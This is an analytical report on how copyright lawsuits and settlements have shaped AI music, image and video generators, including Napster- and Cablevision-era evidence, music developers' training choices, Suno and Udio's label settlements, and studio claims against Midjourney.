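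In a reply to critics, *Copyright and Innovation* (2013), Carrier says he sent every interviewee their quotations and that 28 of them confirmed the wording or suggested minor changes. The law review checked the other three against recordings. These checks establish what people said, but not whether they were right about the cause. The interviewees listed in TorrentFreak's *How Big Music Threatened Startups and Killed Innovation* include a former head of Napster and the founders of two other music services that labels had sued, all with reason to blame the lawsuits. But at least eleven interviewees had been senior figures at labels or the RIAA, and Carrier says their accounts agreed with the rest. Google supported the study with a research award, according to *Innovation trumped by copyright law* (2012), an announcement from his university.

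Steven Marks, the RIAA's general counsel, replied that digital music had flourished. In *Debunking the "Stifling Innovation" Myth* he counted more than 500 licensed services worldwide, ten times as many as a decade earlier. He also said that venture investment in media and entertainment grew by over 50% after the labels won another file-sharing case, against Grokster, in 2005. That was the growth in the sector's share of all venture capital, which rose from 4.6% to 7.1%. By Marks's own numbers, the dollar amount rose by about 40% between 2004 and 2012. Carrier objected that the category also includes films, televisions and sports facilities.

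Both accounts can be true if the lawsuits redirected digital music towards services the labels were willing to license. The interviews can't show how much was lost, because there was no comparable industry without a Napster ruling. Carrier concedes that the harm is hard to pinpoint.

### Cablevision and the investment figures

A study of a later case does have a comparison group. In 2006 the US cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that stored customers' programmes on the company's servers instead of in their homes. Television and film companies sued and won in 2007. In August 2008 the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont reversed the decision. The reversal reassured investors in cloud computing, which stores and processes customers' data remotely.

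In *Lost in the Clouds* (2015), the economists Josh Lerner and Greg Rafert gathered data on venture investment in 243 cloud companies. For each quarter from 2006 to 2010, they calculated cloud computing's share of all venture investment in information technology, both in the United States and in the European Union, where the ruling had no force. They then compared how that share changed in the two places, a method called difference-in-differences. The table shows the shares from their simplest model.

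| | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.19% | 6.35% | +3.16 |
| European Union | 1.17% | 1.76% | +0.59 |
| Difference | | | +2.57 |

The study attributes the extra 2.57 points to the ruling and estimates that this increase was worth about $730 million over two and a half years. Other versions of the calculation give up to about $1.3 billion.

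Several checks support this interpretation. Share prices of 25 listed cloud companies rose 1.2% to 1.4% more than the market around the day of the appeal ruling. Investment in internet companies generally did not jump in a similar way. The effect was clear for companies that store customers' files, which might include copyrighted works, but statistically insignificant for those that mainly sell software online.

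The size of the effect is much less certain. Average US cloud investment rose from $131.0 million a quarter before the ruling to $184.7 million afterwards, an increase of about $540 million over ten quarters. The estimated effect is larger than this increase, so it depends on the assumption that US cloud investment would have fallen without the ruling, as technology investment generally did in the financial crisis. European investment, used for comparison, was only $7.0 million a quarter before the ruling, so a few deals could noticeably change the comparison.

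Lerner and Rafert also report that investment declined in France and Germany, relative to the rest of the EU, after courts there ruled against online video recorders. But their data show no venture investment in French or German cloud companies just before those rulings, so there was no existing investment to decline.

Lerner had presented a first version of the study in November 2011. The Computer and Communications Industry Association paid for that version and helped fund the 2015 one. IP-Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011) lists Google and Microsoft among the association's members.

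### From distributing works to training on them

Both studies concern services that gave users copies of existing works, but AI training is different. Napster was useless without the songs people wanted, whereas a developer can often train a useful model on older, licensed or purchased material. A lawsuit is therefore more likely to redirect an AI developer than to block it. Copying during training is also harder to detect than song sharing on a public network, so the threat of a lawsuit is weaker for a developer that keeps its data secret.

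Record companies frightened other investors by suing Napster's backers, who settled in 2006 and 2007 for what one estimate put at a nine-figure sum. AI investors have been much bolder. Axios' *The big risk behind the AI investment boom* (October 2023) reported that venture capitalists didn't seem to care about the copyright suits, and Suno raised $250 million while the major labels were suing it. Most AI defendants can also afford a long case. ProMarket's *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism* (2026) notes that the main plaintiffs have seldom sued small AI start-ups.

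The threat of statutory damages does carry over from file sharing to training, since the same range applies to both. According to a Jotwell review of Carrier's article, Viacom's suit against YouTube over 160,000 works exposed Google, YouTube's owner, to as much as $24 billion in damages. Google could fight such a claim, while a small company would be more likely to fold.

The Cablevision ruling also answered a fairly narrow question that affected many companies in the same way. But courts may decide fair use in AI training case by case, which *Market Design for AI* (2026) argues would leave developers and creators with little guidance in advance. One AI developer's victory might then reassure investors less than Cablevision's did, because the next developer's data, outputs and effect on the market would be different.

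## Deterrence before any lawsuit: music compared with images, 2020 to 2023

Deterrence is a change that a developer makes because it expects a lawsuit. The record labels first sued AI music generators in June 2024, so a developer that held back on music earlier because of the labels did so in anticipation of a suit. It had some reason to expect one. The labels had sued Napster and later its backers. In 2020 Jay-Z's label filed copyright complaints over YouTube videos that used AI to imitate his voice, according to TechCrunch's *AI music generators could be a boon for artists — but also problematic*. YouTube took the videos down, then restored them because it found the requests incomplete.

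### Scraped pictures, licensed songs

The London company Stability AI backed image and music generators within about a month of each other. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment, in which circumstances change one factor while most others stay the same.

Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. In *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks*, Brooks (2023), the company's head of public policy, described the training data as two billion captioned images from LAION-5B. Hardly anything in that web collection was clearly licensed. Asked whether the company had sought licences from copyright owners, he answered that training was fair use. The company's main concession was to honour creators' requests to leave their work out of future training.

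In September 2022 Harmonai, a music project financed by Stability AI, released Dance Diffusion, a model that generates short clips of sound. Harmonai trained it only on copyright-free recordings and ones that musicians had volunteered. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, explained this choice the week of the release in *Harmonai's Dance Diffusion, Open-Source AI Audio Generation Tool For Music Producers*. It said that diffusion models are prone to memorise their training data, so releasing one trained on copyrighted data could cause legal trouble. It also mentioned respect for artists and the music industry's strict copyright standards, but quoted nobody at Harmonai.

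Memorisation can't explain the difference by itself. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model too, so if the risk of reproducing training data ruled out copyrighted songs, it should also have ruled out copyrighted pictures. The obvious remaining difference is who owns the copyrights. The musician Claire L. Evans, whose band YACHT had made an album with AI, told TechCrunch that she had "no illusion" that Harmonai's motive was ethical. She thought Harmonai avoided copyrighted songs because copyright law in music is "very strict and more aggressively enforced". She was well informed, but she was inferring this from outside Harmonai.

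Harmonai also gave up little by being cautious, because Dance Diffusion was a research project that produced a few seconds of sound at a time and didn't need a huge catalogue. The policy didn't bind anyone else, and early users adapted the model with clips of the Beatles, Billy Joel and Daft Punk.

When Stability AI launched a commercial music product, Stable Audio, in September 2023, it trained only on music it had permission to use. According to The Next Web's *He quit a GenAI leader in protest* (2023), the training data was more than 800,000 files from AudioSparx, a stock music library. Smith (2023), in *Stability AI's outgoing head of audio reckons GenAI is broken*, reported that AudioSparx supplied the files in return for a share of the revenue. Its musicians could opt out of the training, according to sixpeas, in *Stability AI and ethics of genAI for music*. Working with a library let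 Stability AI sign one contract instead of negotiating thousands. But artists and Getty Images had sued the company over its image generator in January 2023, which gave it an extra reason to avoid a second case, so Stable Audio is weaker evidence of deterrence than Dance Diffusion.

Ethics is another possible reason why Stability AI licensed its training music, because its head of audio, Ed Newton-Rex, would apparently have licensed the songs even if no label had ever sued anyone. *Why I just resigned from my job in generative AI* (Newton-Rex, 2023) explains that he left because the company had told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted works was fair use. He disagreed because generated works can compete with the works that developers train on, and he thought the practice wrong whatever the law allowed.

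Newton-Rex's principles probably weren't the only cause. Zach Evans, not Newton-Rex, led the development of Dance Diffusion, and the company kept the policy after Newton-Rex left. *Stable Audio 3* (2026) describes training on 806,284 AudioSparx files and openly licensed recordings from the sound-sharing site Freesound. The developers used software to flag Freesound recordings that appeared to contain at least 30 seconds of music, then sent those to a content-detection company to check for copyrighted material.

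The supply of data also differed, since developers could download billions of captioned pictures but captioned music was scarce. But a company could build an image generator without scraping. Adobe, which had the advantage of owning a stock library, trained its Firefly model on openly licensed images and 300 million stock and public-domain pictures and videos. Stability AI paid for songs but not for pictures, although it believed it had a legal right to use both.

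Meta, whose internal messages discussed pirated books, was also more careful with music. It trained its 2023 music generator, MusicGen, on about 20,000 hours of licensed music and named the sources, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026).

### The founders' reasons

In January 2023 Water & Music, a research group on music and technology, reported on interviews with the founders of seven music AI companies. *Why music AI companies are not flirting with copyright infringement* found that none had released a model trained on large amounts of unlicensed music. Authentic Artists used its own library, and Harmonai and Mubert used music whose creators had agreed to the training. Several founders ruled out building on models like OpenAI's Jukebox, which was trained on copyrighted songs, because they considered doing so too risky and contrary to their values.

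The phrase "RIAA boogeyman", sometimes quoted from this article, was the researchers' own shorthand for the labels' record of enforcement, not a founder's words. The researchers thought that starting with an unlicensed model would almost certainly ruin a music start-up. Some founders estimated that creating original training data instead would cost millions of dollars.

The founders also had ethical and competitive reasons. Many of them and their colleagues were musicians who found taking from other musicians intolerable. Chris McGarry, who founded Authentic Artists, wanted handpicked data that nobody else had, because companies that all train on the same public data struggle to stand out.

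But a company that wanted exclusive recordings could have used free ones as well. The remaining explanations are fear and conscience. Both would have led to the same choice, so the interviews can't show whether either would have been enough alone. The sample of seven companies is also small, and a company secretly training on hit songs would have had little reason to admit it to music industry researchers.

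Newton-Rex, who founded an AI music start-up in 2010, gave a different account of the period in Future of Life Institute's *Will AI Companies Respect Creators' Rights?*, a 2025 podcast. He recalled that for years no commercial developer trained on copyrighted work without a licence, because everyone in the field believed it was illegal. Google's Magenta research team, for example, commissioned recordings to train an AI drummer. Academic researchers used copyrighted work more freely, since non-commercial copying is easier to defend. Then, in 2022, two or three companies released products built on such work and raised billions of dollars, and others copied them.

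If Newton-Rex is right, music developers in 2022 were following an old rule that image and text developers had just dropped, rather than being unusually timid. The labels' reputation may have helped the rule last a little longer in music. Newton-Rex now campaigns for licensing, so he has an interest in remembering the earlier period as law-abiding.

### MusicLM and its memorisation test

Google had far more money than any of these start-ups and much more to lose in court. In January 2023 its researchers described a model that turned text descriptions into several minutes of music (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, *MusicLM*, 2023). They trained it on five million clips totalling 280,000 hours, about 14 times the 19,500 hours that MusicRadar gave for Stable Audio. Their description of the training set doesn't identify its source or any licence.

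MusicLM generates music in two stages. The first produces 25 tokens per second of music, which largely determine the rhythm, structure and part of the melody. The second turns them into 600 finer tokens per second, which set the sound itself. A separate model summarises each training clip in 12 more tokens. It can produce the same kind of summary from a written description, so the researchers could train MusicLM on music without captions and still let users type requests.

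They then checked whether the first stage had memorised its training data. They picked training clips at random and gave the model each clip's summary, along with between zero and ten seconds of its opening. The model generated the next five seconds (125 tokens), always choosing the most likely next token. They counted an exact match only if all 125 tokens matched the clip's real continuation.

Different tokens can represent similar sounds, so they also looked for approximate matches. They counted how often each token appeared in the generated passage and in the real one, then calculated how much change it would take to turn one set of counts into the other, treating swaps between similar tokens as smaller changes. A pair counted as a match if the total change was below a threshold, which they set so that fewer than one in 10,000 unrelated pairs would pass.

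Fewer than 0.2% of clips produced an exact match, even when the model was given ten seconds of the original. About 1% produced an approximate match. The closest approximate matches were mostly monotonous passages with little variety in their tokens. Because the method counts tokens and ignores their order, an approximate match may be a different tune. The second stage also adds further variation.

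Press coverage made this sound worse. ETCentric's *Google's MusicLM AI Can Generate Tunes from Text Prompts* repeated a TechCrunch statement that MusicLM copied about 1% of the music it generated directly from its training songs. The 1% were approximate matches, and they came from a test that gave the model much more help than a user's typed request would.

But the test doesn't show that MusicLM was legally safe. The researchers sampled clips at random, but famous songs are the most likely to be duplicated in the training data and therefore memorised, and their owners are the most likely to sue.

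Google's MusicLM researchers wrote that they had "no plans to release models at this point". TechCrunch inferred that the copying had discouraged Google from releasing the model. The paper gives broader reasons: possible misappropriation of creative work, bias in the training data and cultural appropriation. It doesn't mention lawsuits. Google had also withheld AudioLM, an earlier system for speech and piano music, describing it as purely for research, as Music Ally reported in October 2022. So the decision to withhold MusicLM may have reflected the company's general caution as much as a particular fear of the record labels.

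### Google and the labels

Google held MusicLM back for only about four months. It opened the model to public testing on 10 May 2023, the day its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a large expansion of the company's AI products. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Google trained 'experimental AI' to generate high-fidelity songs from text prompts*, Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, had warned investors a month earlier that training on copyrighted music clearly violated the rights of artists and labels and would put platforms at odds with their partnerships with Universal.

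That second warning has little to do with litigation power. YouTube, which Google owns, needs the labels' music, so a label could hurt Google by withdrawing its catalogue, without filing a suit. A start-up with no streaming service doesn't face a comparable risk.

Google announced its next music model with partners from the music industry. In November 2023 Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023) introduced Lyria and Dream Track, an experiment with YouTube that used the model. Dream Track let a limited group of YouTube creators generate 30-second soundtracks in the voices of nine consenting artists, including Charli XCX, John Legend and T-Pain. Google put an inaudible watermark in the output so that it could identify music made by Lyria. That April, a song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd had caused an uproar. Dream Track also imitated singers'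 voices, but with their permission. Google didn't disclose in the announcement what music it had trained Lyria on.

Three years later, Google restricts access much less. In September 2026 it offered Lyria 3.5 to all users of its Gemini app worldwide. *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user* (Constantin, 2026) describes a model that writes songs a couple of minutes long, with verses, choruses and bridges. Filters block requests for particular artists' voices and for copyrighted lyrics.

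Independent musicians have sued Google, alleging that it trained Lyria 3 on songs they had uploaded to YouTube. Google replied that the musicians have no proof and that YouTube's terms of service gave it permission anyway, according to Ferra.ru's *Google использовала песни с YouTube для обучения ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Verge. The company declined to tell journalists whether it uses YouTube videos to train Lyria. If the argument about the terms succeeds, Google will have a defence that no rival music developer can use against people who upload their own songs.

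### The developers who went ahead

OpenAI had trained on copyrighted songs well before the others. Its 2020 model, Jukebox, learned from 1.2 million of them and could imitate the style of singers such as Katy Perry and Frank Sinatra. OpenAI let anyone download the model, but the licence barred users from selling the music they made with it. TechCrunch thought the company might be anticipating legal challenges. The labels didn't sue over Jukebox, which was no threat to their sales because its songs lacked choruses and often had nonsensical lyrics.

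From 2020 to 2023, OpenAI sold access to image and text models trained on scraped data but didn't follow Jukebox with a commercial music generator. Fear of lawsuits from record labels might explain this, but so might the poor quality of Jukebox's songs.

The table sets out what each developer did.

| Music generator | Training music | What the developer did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Jukebox (OpenAI, 2020) | 1.2 million songs, without permission | Published it for non-commercial use |
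| Dance Diffusion (Harmonai, 2022) | Copyright-free and volunteered recordings | Published it as research |
| MusicLM (Google, 2023) | 280,000 hours, source undisclosed | Withheld it for about four months, then opened a public test |
| MusicGen (Meta, 2023) | About 20,000 hours, licensed | Published it with its data sources |
| Stable Audio (Stability AI, 2023) | About 19,500 hours, licensed | Sold it as a commercial product |
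| Suno and Udio (2023–24) | Recordings used without licences, according to the labels | Sold them as commercial products |

Suno and Udio ignored the old rule and sold complete songs with vocals to the public. The labels' complaint shows that at least one of Suno's early investors preferred this approach.

The limit on what a small company can lose doesn't fully explain why later developers took the risk, because the founders who spoke to Water & Music also ran start-ups and were deterred. But the reward had grown since those founders chose their data. Dance Diffusion made clips of a few seconds in 2022, whereas a year or so later a developer could hope to sell whole songs to millions of people. Developers may also have come to think they were less likely to lose in court. According to Newton-Rex, they reasoned after 2022 that if the most valuable AI companies could rely on fair use, smaller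 ones could too.

Newton-Rex said that AI companies that license their training data struggle to raise money because investors know their costs will be higher than those of competitors who take the data for free. The labels' reputation may have persuaded careful founders to pay for music, but it didn't stop less careful founders from competing with them.

Before the suits, the labels' reputation for suing probably did influence what some developers trained on, most clearly at Stability AI. It had a weaker and briefer effect on what developers released, and it did not block any kind of music generator for long. It was most effective at deterring companies with a business to protect or ties to the music industry, and founders who already wanted to ask permission. It did not deter start-ups that had no such business or ties and whose investors accepted the risk, and those start-ups built the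 products that the labels most wanted to prevent.

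## Redesign under settlement: the music generators Suno and Udio

By 2024 Suno and Udio could turn a typed description into a finished song with vocals, which users could download and post on streaming services. Universal, Sony and Warner sued both start-ups on 24 June 2024, Suno in Boston and Udio in New York. The law firm Manatt noted that film and television companies had largely avoided such joint action.

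Neither start-up withdrew its product. Suno answered in August 2024 that training was fair use and that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* (2026). Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reports that Suno's annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million by February 2026. The largest changes to both products came only when individual labels began settling, sixteen months after they sued.

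### Udio's walled garden

Universal settled with Udio in late October 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025), Udio would launch a subscription service in 2026 where fans could customise, stream and share songs, using AI trained on licensed music from Universal's artists. Udio switched off downloads as soon as it announced the deal. After users protested, it gave them 48 hours to save the songs they had already made. Warner settled with Udio in November.

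The music industry calls such a service a walled garden, because users can't download the songs they make there or distribute them elsewhere. The labels have a clear interest in this restriction. WBUR (2026) reported that users of Suno and Udio had put millions of generated songs online, some of which reached Spotify. According to PayAuthors, Universal and Sony cited a report by the streaming service Deezer in a later complaint against Suno, which said that AI tracks exceeded half of daily new uploads in July 2026. With the restriction in the contract, Universal no longer needs a judge to accept that uploads on this scale count as market harm.

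The timing is strong evidence that the lawsuit caused the change, but Udio also gained a product it could not safely have offered before. *AI Music With Major-Label Support* describes a paid platform on which fans generate music based on recordings by Universal's artists. Without a licence, a service that remixed famous recordings on request would invite legal claims about its outputs, and those claims are much easier to prove than claims about training.

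### Warner's terms for Suno

Warner settled with Suno and Udio in the same month, but on different terms. Suno agreed to launch licensed models, retire its existing ones and limit downloads, according to The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*.

The limits took effect on 3 September 2026. Music Business Worldwide reported that subscribers to the $8 monthly plan may download 20 songs a month, those on the $24 plan may download 60, and free users get seven in total. The Next Web instead says the settlement ends downloads for free users. Paying users can buy more downloads once they reach the limit. Suno's new terms of service also forbid users to record or "stream rip" songs from its site. The labels say Suno collected its own training data by stream ripping.

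Subscribers who use their full download allowance pay 40 cents a song on either plan. Suno has more than two million paying subscribers, who could download at least 40 million songs a month even if all of them were on the cheaper plan. So Suno users can pay to take songs off the platform, but Udio users cannot take them off at all.

Suno has refused to confine songs to its platform. Its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, argued in February 2026 for "open studios, not walled gardens", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). Warner signed with both companies but let Suno keep downloads, so Warner's wishes can't explain why the two products ended up so different. Udio's walled garden more likely came from Universal, which champions the idea and settled with Udio first. Suno's investors and revenue also put it in a better position to hold out, and it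 is still fighting Universal in court.

Other companies obtained terms without suing. The music company BMG was not among the plaintiffs of 2024, yet its August 2026 licence also settled Suno's past use of its works. Believe, which distributes independent artists' music through its service TuneCore, used its control over distribution. In April 2026 it blocked songs made with Suno's models of the time, which could hurt Suno's customers immediately and didn't require hiring a lawyer. It reversed the decision in September, when it joined the licensing programme, according to Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* (2026).

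Suno says artists will choose whether to join what it calls phase two, a set of products built around individual musicians, and will be paid if they do. Axios reported that the singer Ali Gatie was already letting fans remix his music on Suno. Artists' control over whether their music is used for training varies more. Believe includes only participating artists and labels, but Warner decided which of its recordings to provide. The Next Web pointed out that Suno had no payment structure for artists when its licensed models launched, while the labels began earning immediately.

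### What Suno says about v6

Suno released those models, called v6, on 9 September 2026 and retired all earlier ones. In *Introducing v6*, its chief executive, Shulman (2026), called them "our best yet" and said they were faster, more expressive and higher in quality. The main version and a less predictable one, v6-wild, are for subscribers, and a smaller one, v6-mini, is free.

Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Music Business Worldwide that the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data from earlier versions, with nothing from Universal or Sony. He said the team used licensed music and user data, and applied what it had learned about users' tastes and about building models. The licensed music seems to have come mainly from Warner at launch, since Axios described the training data as licensed Warner music and user data, and said Suno was still adding recordings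 from BMG and Believe.

Suno has not said which catalogues it used, how much music they contained or how it carried out the training, as The Next Web noted. Outsiders also can't easily compare v6 with the older models, because Suno has fought to keep secret the number of audio files used to train them. It argued that disclosure would cause "competitive harm", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno asks court to block UMG and Sony from expanding copyright lawsuit*. The quality of v6 would be remarkable if it learned from a tenth of the music its predecessors used, but much less so if Warner handed over millions of recordings.

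The claim that v6 is better rests on Suno's own judgement. In August the company said the new models beat everything it had released on "every metric we've ever measured". When asked how that was possible without recordings from Universal and Sony, the two largest labels, Brody credited research, new model designs and tuning based on users' preferences, and said that much of what improves a model is not its training data. By his account, losing those recordings did Suno little harm. But Suno's older models had learned from them, and the two labels say that v6 learned from the older models.

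### The alleged indirect route

On 18 September, nine days after the launch, Universal and Sony filed their new suit over more than 60,000 recordings, with potential damages of up to $9 billion. Much of the suit repeats the 2024 allegations about the older models, but it also includes claims about v6.

Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, reported that Universal Music and Sony Music accuse Suno of using knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of an existing one, the teacher. The developer of a music generator could have the teacher make songs from a very large number of text descriptions, then train the student on both. The student would acquire much of the teacher's ability in melody, singing and production without processing the recordings that the teacher was trained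 on.

In their complaint, the labels allege that value passed from their recordings to the older models, then to the songs those models generated, and then to v6. They call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree" and argue that training on an infringing model's output only disguises the infringement. They rely on Suno's public statements. According to Schwarzkopp, Shulman said on a *Billboard* podcast that v6 built on the outputs, experience and user data of earlier versions.

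Suno rejects the claim as wrong in fact and law. It says that by "user data" it means records of what users preferred, not audio they uploaded. Suno generates two versions of a song for each request and learns from signals about which one the user liked more.

To learn from listeners' preferences between two versions of a song, however, Suno's software would normally have to process both versions or some description of them. Before v6, an older Suno model would have made both. Suno could have avoided relying on the older model's songs by collecting preferences on early versions of v6, but its public explanation leaves open whether it did. Its statement about uploads doesn't cover generated songs. Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026) reports the company as saying that v6 learned from its community's creations as well as their preferences. Most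 of those creations would be songs made by Suno's older models, and its terms of service allow it to use them to improve later ones.

The two sides may therefore disagree more about how much v6 gained from the old models than about whether it gained anything. If Suno distilled v6 from an older model, v6 learned much of its musical ability from generated songs. If Suno used only preferences, v6 learned to make music from licensed recordings, and the older songs only helped adjust its output to listeners' tastes. Internal records would show which is closer to the truth, but the allegation of distillation has not yet been tested.

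Even proof of distillation might not be enough for the labels. Under section 114 of the US Copyright Act, rights in a sound recording cover its actual sounds and don't extend to newly recorded imitations, even close ones. Suno has pointed out in the 2024 case that the labels don't appear to allege that its outputs infringe their recordings. If the generated songs are lawful, Suno can argue that training on them copies nothing that Universal or Sony owns. The labels' best answer is that Suno would be profiting a second time from its original copying, which a court could consider when setting damages or deciding what Suno must stop doing.

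If the labels' argument succeeds, a developer couldn't remedy the infringement in one model by licensing music for the next, unless it also discarded everything the old model had produced. If the argument fails, a developer could copy music without permission, use the resulting model to help build a licensed one, and then retire the first. It might still owe damages for the first model, but could keep much of the benefit.

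The labels also use Suno's licences against it. According to Schwarzkopp, the complaint cites the deals with Warner, BMG and Believe as proof that a market for AI training licences exists, which would support a finding of market harm. The Next Web's *Sony sued Udio again over 30,000 songs* reports that Sony makes the same argument against Udio, which has signed with Universal, Warner and several others. Each settlement thus somewhat weakens the start-up's fair use defence against any label that hasn't settled. Judges may discount this evidence, since a company can buy a licence to end a costly dispute without believing it needed one.

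### YouTube downloads and the plea of copyright misuse

In September 2025, the month Anthropic's settlement over pirated books became public, the labels asked to add a claim against Suno. They alleged that it had obtained many, if not all, of their recordings by stream-ripping them from YouTube, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno* (2025). Suno had told them four months earlier that it had downloaded audio from the site.

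YouTube hides the address of each audio or video file behind a regularly changing code, known as a rolling cipher. Its own player solves the code so that users can watch, and download tools such as YT-DLP solve it the same way. Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to a work. Suno argues that the cipher prevents only copying, since anyone can watch YouTube's videos, and that the labels confuse copying with access. Bloomberg Law's *AI Song Generator Objects to Labels' Request to Add Piracy Claim* (October 2025) reported this argument, and Suno has called the labels' claim "a gambit" to evade fair use.

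Judge Dennis Saylor let the labels add the claim on 18 August 2026, which means only that they may try to prove it. In its answer of 1 September, Suno formally admitted the downloads but denied that the labels have standing to sue over them. The admission settles most of the factual dispute about how Suno obtained the recordings, but not the legal dispute. According to Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit* (2026), the new allegations might make it easier for the labels to defeat the fair use defence. According to Begeek, a hack of Suno's data had also revealed in July that the company scraped millions of songs and lyrics from YouTube Music, Deezer and the lyrics site Genius.

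Suno also pleads copyright misuse. According to Music Business Worldwide, the company accuses the labels of anticompetitive conduct that prolongs an illegal monopoly in music. If a court agreed, it could refuse to enforce the labels' copyrights against Suno until the misuse stopped. Suno has made the accusation in the same words since August 2024, before the recent expansion of the case. Udio, which shares Suno's law firm, Latham & Watkins, uses the same language, and neither company has yet had to prove the accusation.

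### No fair use ruling in Massachusetts, a defeat in Munich

The Massachusetts court has not decided whether Suno's training was fair use. Saylor's August rulings concerned what the labels could add to their case. PayAuthors reports that on 30 October Suno asked him to pause the September suit until he rules on fair use in the 2024 one, arguing that both concern the same downloads and training. The motions in the 2024 case aren't due until June 2027, so if Saylor grants the pause, the dispute over v6 will be on hold until at least then.

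On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court found that Suno had infringed copyright, in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers. Schwarzkopp wrote that the court had rejected the argument that the training was fair use, although German law has specific exceptions rather than a general fair use defence. Suno disagreed with the judgment and said it would consider its options, which include an appeal.

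GEMA licenses songs, while the record labels license recordings. This matters for Suno's design because copyright in a song covers the melody and words no matter who performs them. A generated track that closely imitates a hit could infringe the songwriter's copyright even if it uses none of the sounds on the record, and licensing recordings from Warner doesn't remove that risk. The Munich ruling against Suno can't have first prompted it to replace its models, because it had promised Warner to do so eight months earlier. It launched v6 worldwide six weeks after the ruling.

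Suno's licences have not stopped other owners from suing. Koda, GEMA's Danish counterpart, sued in November 2025, and Canada's SOCAN sued in September 2026. The publisher Round Hill Music says that its damages could reach $1 billion or more and that it doesn't intend to settle. The singer Jason Isbell and three other artists have brought a proposed class action over the use of their names and likenesses. *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026) reports that groups that own music rights to tracks by Elvis Presley and Eminem also sued in November.

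### Which changes were steering

Most changes to Suno and Udio followed from settlements, but they affected users in different ways. The verdicts in the table are matters of judgement because the full settlement terms are private.

| Change | Link to a settlement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Udio ends downloads | Came with Universal's settlement | Blocked on Udio, still possible on Suno |
| Udio becomes a service for playing with licensed songs | Part of Universal's settlement | Redirected |
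| Suno retires its older models | Part of Warner's settlement | Redirected, since v6 replaced them at once |
| Suno limits downloads | Part of Warner's settlement | Made dearer for heavy users |
| Suno trains v6 without Universal or Sony | Warner required licensed models; the other two haven't licensed | Redirected, if v6 is as independent as Suno says |
| Suno shares revenue with labels | Part of its licensing agreements | Made dearer for Suno |
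| Suno plans remixes with artists who opt in | Follows from its licences | Made possible by permission |

Suno's change of training data is the clearest example of steering at the company. Suno maintains in court that it may lawfully train on Universal's and Sony's recordings, yet it left them out of v6. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that this was "part of getting our partners and the industry more comfortable". He described the partnerships mainly as a way to build new products, so Suno had commercial motives too. But Suno had trained on the labels' music without asking until they sued, and its first licence with a major label was part of a settlement.

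Delay is harder to establish. Suno promised licensed models in November 2025 and delivered them roughly ten months later. Negotiating with labels probably took some of that time, but so did research on v6, and nobody outside the company knows when an unlicensed successor would have been ready. Customers could keep using the older models in the meantime.

None of this has blocked the capability to generate a full song from a sentence. Universal and Sony might still block it at Suno. They have asked the court to order the company to stop using their recordings immediately. If a judge decided that v6 depends on those recordings, an order could cover the new models too. Suno has already retired its old models, so it would then have nothing to sell until it trained a replacement or signed the remaining licences.

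## Images and video: power over recognisable outputs

In music, the companies that own most of the famous recordings have pressed Suno and Udio into changing their products. Pictures are owned both by millions of illustrators and photographers with a few works each and by a handful of film studios whose characters almost anyone can recognise. Members of both groups have sued Midjourney, a San Francisco company that sells AI images and videos by subscription, so we can compare how they have fared against the same defendant.

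### Why characters are easier to defend than styles

Copyright protects particular drawings but not an artist's style, so an illustrator has no copyright claim over a new picture in their style unless it closely resembles a specific work. In the main lawsuit by artists, the plaintiffs brought a trademark-law claim over the distinctive look of their work. Judge William Orrick told them they had no protection over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings", as IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reported. He let the claim continue because it rested on a combination of features and on the use of the artists' names.

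US courts protect a distinctive fictional character separately from any one picture of it, so a generated image of Darth Vader riding a bicycle can infringe copyright even though no such scene appears in a film.

Output claims are cheap to prepare. A studio's lawyer enters a short prompt, saves the result and puts it next to a picture from the film, and jurors can see the resemblance. A training claim depends on files that only the developer holds, and judges have so far tended to accept that training is transformative. A generated picture of Darth Vader is harder to defend as transformative because the studio sells posters of him.

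Studios can also use the outputs as evidence that a model was trained on their works. Disney and Universal argue that Midjourney could not draw their characters on request unless it had copied their works. An illustrator can rarely make that argument, because a moody dragon painting could reflect thousands of other people's pictures.

In output claims, the difficulty is instead deciding who made the copy. Midjourney says its users make the copies, since they write the prompts. In 2026, in Sony's case against the internet provider Cox, the Supreme Court made it harder to hold a service responsible for its users' infringement. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox*, an owner must now show either that the service actively induced the infringement or that it has no substantial lawful use. In July Midjourney asked the judge to reject the studios' contributory infringement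 claim on this basis, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) reported. If the judge agrees, the studios could still pursue their main allegation, that Midjourney itself makes and displays the copies.

The two sides also describe the scale of the problem differently. Midjourney says that the vast majority of the more than a billion images its users have made have nothing to do with the studios. The magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence wrote in June 2026 that the case involves "tens of millions" of prompts associated with the studios' works. Both statements can be true, because tens of millions is a small percentage of a billion.

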